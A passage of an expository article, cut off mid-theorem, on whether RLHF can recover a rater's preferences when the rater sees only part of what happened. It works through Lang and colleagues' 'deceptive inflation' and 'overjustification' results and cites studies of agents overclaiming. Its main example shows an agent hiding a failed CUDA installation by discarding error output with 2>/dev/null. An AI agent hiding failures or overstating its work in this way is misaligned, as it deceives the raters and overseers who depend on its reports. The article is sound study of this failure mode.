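# Can feedback from a rater who sees only part of what happened reveal the rater's true preferences?

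## Learning preferences from comparisons, and what it means to recover them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. A person, the *rater*, looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm, the *learner*, estimates a numerical score that would explain them. Further training then adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores highly. Developers of large language models use RLHF after training a model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this extra stage is useful because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

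The rater often sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT, which can read web pages in the background while the user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down sees only the reply. Someone judging a coding agent may read only the end of a log that is thousands of lines long. The rater's choices then depend on both their preferences and their guesses about what they didn't see. Recovering the preferences means separating them from the guesses, and given exact definitions, we can determine mathematically whether that is possible.

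### States, trajectories and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in one of finitely many *states*. The system takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states in one episode, $\vec s = s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$.

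A *reward function* $R$ assigns every state a number, its worth to the rater. The *return* of a trajectory adds these numbers up:

$$G(\vec s) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the average return of the trajectories it produces, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

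Take a coding assistant that has to repair a program. It can patch the program, which always leaves it running but slow, or rewrite it, which leaves it working well half the time and crashed the other half. That makes three possible trajectories:

- A: start, rewritten, working
- B: start, patched, slow
- C: start, rewritten, crashed

Suppose the rater values the state "working" at 3, "slow" at 1 and everything else at 0, with no discounting. The returns of A, B and C are then 3, 1 and 0. Rewriting has an expected return of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 and patching has an expected return of 1, so the best policy is to rewrite.

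### The Boltzmann choice rule

The learner has no access to these numbers. It has only the rater's choices, and it needs an assumption about how someone with given returns would choose. Nearly all of the theory uses the *Boltzmann choice rule*, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\vec s \succ \vec s\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec s) - G(\vec s\,'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

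The left side is the probability that the rater prefers $\vec s$ to $\vec s\,'$. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in return into a probability. If two trajectories have equal returns, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. As the gap widens, the rater becomes nearly certain to prefer the one with the higher return, so most mistakes occur when the returns are close. The positive number $\beta$ sets how sensitive the rater is to differences in return. With $\beta = 1$, the rater of the coding assistant prefers A to B with probability 0.881, B to C with probability 0.731, and A to C with probability 0.953.

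People do not really choose this way. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the rule as an optimistic assumption, because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those of the idealised one. This defence works well for negative results. If even a Boltzmann rater's choices leave something undetermined, there is little reason to expect a real person's choices to settle it. The defence is weaker for positive results, since a proof that an ideal rater's feedback is sufficient does not carry over to real raters without further argument.

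### Why full observation suffices

Suppose for now that the rater sees every state. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, and the learner can run the rule backwards. If the rater prefers $\vec s$ to $\vec s\,'$ with probability $p$, then

$$G(\vec s) - G(\vec s\,') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The three choice probabilities above give back the differences:

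| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 7.39 | 2 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 |
| A over C | 0.953 | 20.1 | 3 |

If the learner sets the return of C to 0, the returns of B and A must be 1 and 3. Setting C to 10 makes them 11 and 13, and the predicted choices stay the same. So comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result, which is the benchmark in the literature on hidden information. A quantity is *identifiable* when unlimited feedback would determine it up to differences that do not matter.

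The rater's mistakes give the learner useful information. A rater who never erred would always pick A over B and B over C, so the learner would get only the order. Returns of 3, 2 and 0 have the same order as 3, 1 and 0, but they make patching worth 2 while rewriting is still worth 1.5, so the best policy changes. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy Boltzmann comparisons carry strictly more information than noiseless ones, because the frequency of the mistakes shows the size of the gap. They also stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The learner needs the true probability for each pair, which in practice means repeating the same comparison many times.

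Recovering preferences also requires comparing the right pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are determined up to one constant only if the graph linking compared items is connected. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs leaves a separate constant undetermined for each group. The same problem arises with language models, because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that one can then add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. This is harmless as long as the system has no influence over which prompts it receives, because the constants then change every policy's average score by the same amount.

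### How much the choice rule is doing

The last row of the table was redundant, because the other two differences, 2 and 1, already add up to 3. This redundancy lets us partly check the rule. Had the rater preferred A to C only 80 per cent of the time, the difference would have been 1.39, and no set of returns would fit all three comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the rule can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if the odds for each pair equal a ratio $h(y)/h(y')$, with one positive number $h$ for each option. The odds around any closed loop of comparisons must therefore multiply to 1. When the condition fails, standard training still returns the Boltzmann model closest to the data on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset, so what the learner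 recovers from such a rater depends partly on which comparisons were collected.

Passing the check does not prove the rule correct, though. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others and who have default leanings unrelated to value. For a pair $i, j$ with rewards $v_i$ and $v_j$, the log-odds become

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

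where $\beta_{ij}$ measures attention and $\eta_{ij}$ the default. Now any rewards at all fit any data, because one can pick the defaults to make up the difference. The coding assistant's rater could secretly value the crash at 3, the slow program at 1 and the working one at 0. Defaults of 3 in favour of A over B, 3 in favour of B over C and 6 in favour of A over C would produce exactly the probabilities in the table. That is a silly rater, but no quantity of comparisons rules it out, and neither does a larger neural network.

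A milder version of the problem arises if the noise may differ from one answer to another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, with Gaussian noise, comparisons alone cannot determine both the average reward of each answer and its spread. The ordinary Boltzmann rule avoids this problem because it fixes the noise in advance. Treating $\beta$ as known is also an assumption about the noise. If the learner does not know $\beta$, the choices determine only the product $\beta G$, so the scale of the returns remains unknown. This is harmless, since multiplying every return by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

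Feedback determines the return only in combination with an assumed model of the rater. That model is just a choice rule when the rater sees the whole trajectory, but it must also include what the rater believes when part of the trajectory is hidden.

### Reward, return and best policy

Recovering a rater's preferences can mean recovering one of three things, from most to least ambitious: the reward function, which gives the worth of each state; the return function, which gives the worth of each whole trajectory; or the best policy. Comparisons of complete trajectories are enough to recover the return function and the best policy, but generally not the reward function.

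The coding assistant shows why. A second rater could assign the state "rewritten" a reward of 1 instead of 0, "working" 2 instead of 3, and "crashed" −1 instead of 0. Trajectory A is still worth 1 + 2 = 3, C is still worth 1 − 1 = 0, and B has not changed. The second rater gives credit earlier, for the rewrite itself, and takes it back at the end. Comparisons of whole episodes could not distinguish this rater from the original one.

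This kind of change is called *potential shaping*. In its general form the reward belongs to a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a function $\Phi$ assigns each state a number, its potential. The new reward is

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the shaping terms are summed along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term is zero because terminal states have zero potential by definition or, in an endless episode, because discounting shrinks it to zero. This leaves $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. If all starting states have the same potential $k$, every return drops by $k$. In the example, $\Phi$ is 1 at "rewritten" and 0 elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues also proved the converse, that two reward functions whose returns differ by a constant on every possible trajectory must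 be related by potential shaping, apart from arbitrary differences at transitions the system can never reach. Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories therefore determine the reward exactly up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and arbitrary changes at unreachable transitions.

Adding a constant $c$ to every return doesn't change which policy is best. A policy's value is a probability-weighted average of returns, and the probabilities sum to one, so every policy's value rises by $c$. If $c = 10$, the value of rewriting rises from 1.5 to 11.5 and the value of patching from 1 to 11, so rewriting still ranks higher. The second grade of recovery is therefore enough for the third.

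However, a learner could get the return function badly wrong and still arrive at the best policy. For example, rewriting is best whether the returns are 3, 1 and 0 or 30, 1 and 0. Skalse and colleagues give a general test: a source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. Ambiguity in the return is therefore a sign of a possible problem, but one still has to check whether it affects the policy.

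The guarantee covers only the environment in which the comparisons took place. Suppose an update makes it possible for a rewrite to end in a slow program. The original rewards give that trajectory 0 + 1 = 1, and the altered table of state rewards gives it 1 + 1 = 2. The two tables agreed on everything that could happen before the update, but they disagree on the new case. Potential shaping proper, which attaches rewards to moves, avoids this problem and preserves the best policies in every environment. But comparisons provide no information about rewards in places the system could never reach, so no method can offer guarantees about a new environment made up largely of such places.

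### Observations and the rater's beliefs

To model a rater who sees only part of what happened, Lang and colleagues add an *observation* for each state, possibly with some randomness, and give the rater the sequence of observations instead of the trajectory. Several trajectories may produce the same observation sequence. The rater therefore forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, the probability they assign to trajectory $\vec s$ having produced the observation sequence $\vec o$. These probabilities form the *belief matrix* $\mathbf{B}$, which has a row for each observation sequence and a column for each trajectory. Each row sums to one.

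Say the rater of the coding assistant learns only whether the program runs at the end. Trajectories A and B now look identical. One possible belief matrix is:

| What the rater sees | A: rewritten, working | B: patched, slow | C: rewritten, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The program has crashed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rater still follows the Boltzmann rule, but compares expected returns under these beliefs. Multiplying the belief matrix by the list of returns gives those expectations, one for each observation sequence, and the rule becomes

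$$P(\vec o \succ \vec o\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,((\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o\,'))\big)$$

This rater values a running program at 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, its *observation return*, and a crashed one at 0. The rater therefore prefers the running program with probability 0.818. If the rater sees everything, $\mathbf{B}$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the rule reduces to the earlier one.

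Inverting the sigmoid still works, but it now gives only one number, 1.5, and determining the returns of three trajectories takes two. Returns of 0 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C would also give 1.5, and they make patching the best policy. Lang and colleagues call this kind of freedom in the return function the *ambiguity*. It remains even with unlimited feedback and full knowledge of $\mathbf{B}$. Unlike potential shaping, it can leave the learner without information it needs about what the rater wants.

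### The fixed rater

The question of recovery is clearest for a *fixed rater*, whose reward function, belief rule and view of events do not change over time or with the system being judged. The choice rule and its $\beta$ also stay constant.

The least obvious part is that the belief rule stays fixed when the system changes. In the matrix above, the row for a running program is what Bayes' rule gives a rater who expects the assistant to rewrite four times in ten. A successful rewrite (A) then has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and a patch has 0.6, so the rater gives A a probability of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 on seeing a running program. Suppose training turns the assistant into one that always rewrites. Every running program is now a case of A, but the fixed rater still gives A a probability of 0.25. The beliefs don't have to come from Bayes' rule either, since Lang and colleagues allow any probabilities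 that sum to one, including foolish ones.

They also assume that what the rater sees depends only on the states of the environment, and they do not address systems that may misreport their own results. They treat the rater as stateless, with no moods and no memory of earlier comparisons.

One reason Lang and colleagues give for assuming a single rater with fixed values and beliefs is that developers often give their raters a written standard, such as a constitution or a model specification, so that many individuals judge as if with one set of values. This is more convincing for the reward function than for the beliefs, because two people can apply the same standard faithfully and still disagree about what probably happened when the log doesn't show it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may differ from person to person. A better reason is that the learner estimates each choice probability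 from repeated answers to the same question, which makes sense only if the same rater, in effect, answers each time. A fixed rater also rules out disagreement between raters and changes of mind, so any failure to recover the preferences must come from what the rater could not see.

### Hidden from the rater, or hidden from the learner

Several related lines of research also study hidden information in preference learning, sometimes under the name "partial observability", but in them the learner lacks information rather than the rater.

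*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects the rater's choice but is missing from the learner's data. The rater's identity is the standard example. In one hypothetical case, users of a chatbot for college applicants say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users are well off and mildly prefer other content, 80 per cent of the comparisons go against the grant, however badly the remaining fifth need it. The authors prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the alternatives, and this ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In this example the problem comes from pooling users with different needs, and it can arise even if each user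 fully understands the options.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) allows for a single rater whose internal state changes during the interaction. For example, a reader may grow amused or frustrated over the course of a text, and the reward at each step depends on that mood. The learner observes every state of the environment but never the mood. This is close to the reverse of the case above, because the rater sees everything but their internal state doesn't stay fixed.

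*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the setting easiest to confuse with the present question, because beliefs about hidden states are central there as well. In that setting, the beliefs belong to the learner, which receives noisy observations, estimates a model of how the environment behaves, and uses that model to infer which states the environment was probably in. Errors in the model distort the inferred beliefs and then the estimated reward. The paper's error bound has one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another, due to the faulty model, that further comparisons do not directly reduce. The preference labels follow the expected reward under the correct beliefs given the observations, so the setting does not include a rater who draws the wrong conclusion from a clean-looking log. Learning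 from such a rater requires an account of the rater's own beliefs.

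## What training learns if it assumes the rater saw everything

Standard RLHF has no belief matrix, so the learner treats every choice as a judgement of the whole trajectory, as though the rater had seen each state. This is a *naive learner*, whereas a *belief-aware learner* models what the rater saw and believed.

For the coding assistant, the naive learner ends up with the wrong policy. The rater sees only whether the program runs, and so is indifferent between two running programs. The naive learner treats the rater's choices as comparisons of full trajectories and infers returns of 1.5 for A (rewritten, working), 1.5 for B (patched, slow) and 0 for C (rewritten, crashed). It therefore estimates that patching is worth 1.5 and rewriting only ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, so training produces an assistant that always patches. The true value of patching to the rater is 1, and that of rewriting is 1.5.

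### The observation return

Lang and colleagues work out what a naive learner infers when observations are *deterministic*, meaning that a given trajectory $\vec s$ always produces the same observation sequence $\vec O(\vec s)$. The rater's choices depend on the difference between $(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec O(\vec s))$ and $(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec O(\vec s\,'))$. The learner assumes that they depend on the difference between two returns, $\tilde G(\vec s)$ and $\tilde G(\vec s\,')$. When it inverts the sigmoid, it gets

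$$\tilde G(\vec s) - \tilde G(\vec s\,') = (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec O(\vec s)) - (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec O(\vec s\,'))$$

If we hold $\vec s\,'$ fixed as a reference, everything that involves it is a constant. Up to that constant, the learner has inferred the observation return of each trajectory:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec O(\vec s))$$

A naive learner assumes that the rater saw everything, so it mistakes the return that the rater expects, given the visible part of a trajectory, for the true return. Let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average of this expected return over the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces. Lang and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that, with unlimited comparisons, the policies the learner considers optimal are those that maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, so training selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

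The derivation fails if observations are random. Suppose a trajectory produces a log worth 4 to the rater half the time and a log worth 0 otherwise, and the rater compares it with an alternative worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the rater prefers it with probability 0.982 when the log is worth 4 and 0.5 when the log is worth 0, or 0.741 overall. Inverting the sigmoid gives a difference of 1.05, but the average difference is 2.

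Lang and colleagues also assume that the learner can represent any return function. The observation return may not be a sum of rewards for single states, so a learner restricted to such sums might only approximate it. That restriction makes no difference for the coding assistant, because rewards of 1.5 for "working" and "slow" and 0 for everything else reproduce the observation return exactly.

A naive learner can also be described as having a wrong model of the rater's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes classical RLHF as assuming that the rater's beliefs always match what happened. Under that assumption, the return function that fits the feedback is the observation return. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about AI systems that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable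 pattern during training, every agent that meets the paper's standard of robust capability will reproduce the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. A fixed rater's mistakes are highly learnable because the same observation always leads to the same beliefs.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF that has no separate step for estimating rewards. It might seem to avoid the problem, since it never explicitly infers a return function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual final stage of RLHF, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_0$. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

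$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The Boltzmann rule depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. A developer can therefore adjust the language model's probabilities until the first term predicts the rater's choices.

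That first term is still a reward function fitted to the same choices. If the choices reflect how good the answers looked, so does the fitted reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent every reward function compatible with the Boltzmann rule, up to a constant for each prompt, so it can represent the observation return. The penalty only limits how strongly the model responds to that return. If one answer looks one unit better than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{1/\lambda}$ relative to the starting model, which is about 7.4 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

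In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) developed a method for tasks with several steps that reduces to DPO when there is only one step. They proved that it converges to the optimal policy for the reward function that best fits the preferences, with an added term to make that function unique. Lang and colleagues point out that when the rater sees only part of what happened, the best-fitting return function is again the observation return.

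### Overestimation and underestimation

A policy can look better than the truly best one in two ways: the rater may overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define the two errors for a single trajectory as

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big)$$

and write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy. The coding assistant's rater overestimates B by 0.5, underestimates A by 1.5, and is right about C. Patching therefore has an average overestimation error of 0.5 and no underestimation error. Rewriting has no overestimation error and an average underestimation error of 0.75.

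Each error gives rise to a type of failure, which Lang and colleagues define relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error $\bar E^+$ and its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error $\bar E^-$ and its true value $J$ are both lower than the reference policy's.

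In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who helped develop the definitions, illustrated them to Filan with a child whose parents have asked for the house to be cleaned. Sweeping the dirt under the sofa is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are watching television, see that work is going on. This makes the parents' beliefs more accurate, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking in front of the television.

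Neither definition mentions intent. Emmons explained that this was deliberate, because the system may have no model of the rater's mind and may have found the behaviour by trial and error. The choice of reference policy matters more, because a system compared with the most informative policy possible would count as deceptive for leaving out irrelevant facts, such as the contents of a phone book. Lang and colleagues instead use the truly optimal policy as the reference. They measure errors only in the return, so facts the rater doesn't care about have no effect.

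Despite its name, "overjustification" doesn't require the assistant to demonstrate anything to the rater. Compared with rewriting, patching is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It is deceptive inflation because its overestimation error is higher (0.5 against 0) and it looks better (1.5 against 0.75). It is overjustification because its underestimation error is lower (0 against 0.75) and its true value is lower (1 against 1.5). Yet the patching assistant demonstrates nothing to the rater. The underestimation disappears because the assistant no longer produces the good result that the rater failed to appreciate.

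### At least one of the two failures must occur

Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues assumes deterministic observations. Let $\pi^*$ be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof needs only one identity. On any trajectory at most one of the two errors is above zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

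$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises the apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the true value $J$, so the right side increases. The left side must increase too, which requires a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. If the overestimation error is higher, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen. If the underestimation error is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because $J$ has also fallen.

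*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality requiring that the gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ rise by at least as much as the true value falls. Replacing rewriting with patching raises the gap by 1.25, from −0.75 to 0.5, and lowers the true value by 0.5.

The theorem doesn't imply that a naive learner always fails, since the behaviour that looks best may also be the best. Checking whether the rater overestimates the system isn't enough to detect a failure either. Lang and colleagues construct cases of failure and success, each with and without overestimation. In one case, the rater cannot tell option a from option b, or option c from option d, and considers all four equally likely. Suppose they are worth 10, −100, 6 and 4. To the rater, a looks worth −45 because it might be b, and c looks worth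 5 because it might be d. If an attempt at d sometimes ends in b, training settles on c. The rater underestimates c by 1, yet c is worth 4 less than a, the best option.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the installation command, which discards any error messages but still lets a success appear in the log. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

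Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the rater, a successful CUDA installation 10, a logged failure −5 and a hidden failure −5 − *r*, where *r* measures how much the rater dislikes concealment. Let $p_H$ be the rater's *suspicion*, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers. With *r* = 1 and a suspicion of 0.5, the returns after the agent has installed the drivers are:

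| What happened next | What the log shows | True return | Observation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA succeeded | Drivers, then CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The first two rows have the same observation return because they produce the same log: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

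Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Logging openly is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater sees it as worth the same. Hiding errors is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0, but to the rater it appears to be worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and appears to be worth −2. Training that assumes the rater saw everything therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, because that has the highest apparent value. This is deceptive inflation, since compared with logging openly, the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5.

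We can calculate how suspicious the rater would have to be to prevent this. Hiding and logging look the same when the installation succeeds, so only failures matter. A hidden failure looks like $1 - p_H(5+r)$ and a logged one like −4. Hiding looks better when

$$1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

For *r* = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so a rater who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent stop will still reward concealment. The threshold falls to 0.5 for *r* = 5 and 0.2 for *r* = 20, because a rater who hates concealment marks a log down heavily on slight suspicion. The chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, as long as failure is possible.

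The threshold also shows why Theorem 4.5 requires that the truly optimal policy not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. At a suspicion of exactly 5/6, hiding and logging both have a $J_{\text{obs}}$ of 3.5. Training might select hiding, which is truly worse, but this would not count as deceptive inflation because hiding doesn't look strictly better than logging. It would not count as overjustification either, because neither policy has any underestimation error.

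Lang and colleagues checked the formula in simulation. They fitted a reward model to a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for it, using different values of *r* and of the rater's suspicion. The agent switched from hiding to logging at the values the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra, but the test involved no human raters.

Real agents often fail in ways that a rater could easily miss. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 12 models on business tasks and checked the resulting databases directly. Of 79,853 failed attempts, about 85 per cent ended with a final response that looked like a normal completion. In 81 per cent, the agent had also taken at least one action that changed something, and in 67 per cent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. These numbers describe what was visible and don't establish that training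 on ratings caused the failures.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents commonly oversell incomplete work and considers two explanations. The first is the mechanism described above, in which a rater may prefer a report that claims full coverage to one that admits gaps, and training then penalises the admission. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Only the first explanation requires a rater who can't see what happened.

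### Attempting a doomed installation

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and that the rater's suspicion is 0.9, with *r* still 1. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But the log then shows only the drivers, and this rater is nearly sure that it hides a failure. The rater therefore estimates the return as 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4.

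Attempting the installation and logging the result openly is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the rater sees that value accurately. Hiding errors appears to the rater to be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4.4) = −2.86. The naive learner therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, so that the rater can see from the log that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true value falls from 1 to −2.5.

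Emmons agreed with Filan that overjustification can be seen as a tax on caution. It resembles costly signalling in economics, where someone accepts a loss to prove a real virtue, except that here the rater bears the loss while the agent does better on its training objective.

### Whether a suspicious enough rater would solve the problem

Given this threshold, one simple remedy is to tell raters to assume the worst about anything they can't see. This works in the first case, where, with an even chance of success and a suspicion above 5/6, the naive learner selects open logging, which is truly best. The suspicion doesn't lower the ratings of open logging, because an agent that always attempts the installation and logs the result never leaves a log with only the drivers in it.

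In the second case, the best policy leaves exactly that log every time, and suspicion counts against it. With a one-in-ten chance of success and *r* = 1, the three policies look like this to raters with different levels of suspicion:

| Policy | True value | Suspicion 0 | Suspicion 0.5 | Suspicion 0.9 | Suspicion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | 1 | −2 | −4.4 | −5 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | 2 | −0.7 | −2.86 | −3.4 |
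| Attempt CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Stopping never looks best. A trusting rater gets an agent that hides errors, and a suspicious rater gets one that makes futile attempts in the open. Lang and colleagues prove this for every chance of success $p$ below 1/3, the range in which stopping is truly best. Hiding looks better than stopping by

$$p\,\big(10 + p_H(5+r)\big)$$

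which is positive whenever success is possible at all. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Hiding produces the same log when the installation fails and a visible success when it doesn't, so it looks better however the rater interprets the ambiguous log.

The right level of suspicion also depends on what the system does, which depends on the ratings. Filan noted that a rater who expects deception 80 per cent of the time may get a system that overjustifies, while one who expects it 1 per cent of the time may get a system that deceives. A rater who knows the policy adjusts their beliefs to the system that training produces, but a fixed rater does not.

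Perhaps the rater could give strategic ratings instead of sincere ones. In the installation example, the rater would score a visible success no higher than a log that shows only the drivers. That would remove the apparent advantage of hiding over stopping, but it is odd to ask this of someone whose job is to reward good work.

Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which no rating rule leads the agent to prefer the best option. The agent chooses between a, b and c, and c is by far the best, although an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. The rater can't tell b from c, so the learner must give them the same value whatever rule the rater uses. If that value is higher than a's, the agent chooses b, because an attempt at c might end in a. If it is lower, the agent chooses a. If all the values are equal, the learner has no reason to prefer c.

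## The exact condition for recovery when the rater's beliefs are known

A naive learner goes wrong because it has the wrong model of the rater. Suppose a belief-aware learner has the right model, so it knows what the rater saw, the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and the sensitivity $\beta$. Lang and colleagues work out exactly how much this learner can discover about the return function from unlimited comparisons. This depends on which changes to the returns would leave the rater's choices the same, and on which returns the rater could have.

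### Changes that leave the feedback the same

The belief matrix turns a list of returns, one for each trajectory, into a list of expected returns, one for each observation sequence. Some changes to the returns average out to zero for every observation sequence. The set of all such changes is the *kernel* of the matrix, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$.

When the coding assistant's rater sees a running program, they give A (rewritten, working) a probability of 0.25 and B (patched, slow) 0.75. Raising the return of A by 3 and lowering that of B by 1 changes the expected return by 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. The kernel consists of this change, (3, −1, 0), and all its multiples. Subtracting it from the true returns gives 0, 2 and 0, the misleading alternative from earlier.

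If the kernel contains only the zero change, written $\{0\}$, the matrix is *injective*: different returns always lead to different expected returns.

### Returns that state rewards can produce

The return is a sum of rewards for single states, which makes it *time-separable*. It can be written as a matrix product, $G = \mathbf{\Gamma} R$, where $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state. Each entry is the number of times the trajectory visits the state, except that with discounting a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. The *image* of the matrix, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, is the set of all return functions that some table of state rewards can produce.

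Suppose that a rewrite and a patch could each leave the program either working or slow. For any state rewards, the four returns then satisfy

$$G(\text{rewritten, working}) + G(\text{patched, slow}) = G(\text{rewritten, slow}) + G(\text{patched, working})$$

because both sides add up the same rewards. A rater who preferred rewrites to patches only when the program ended up working would violate this equation, so no table of state rewards could describe that rater.

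The *ambiguity* is the overlap of the two sets, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$. It contains the changes to the return that state rewards could produce but the rater's choices could not reveal.

### The theorem and its proof

A return function $\tilde G$ that comes from state rewards is *feedback-compatible* if it gives the same choice probability as the true return $G$ for every pair of observation sequences. Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues states that $\tilde G$ is feedback-compatible if and only if

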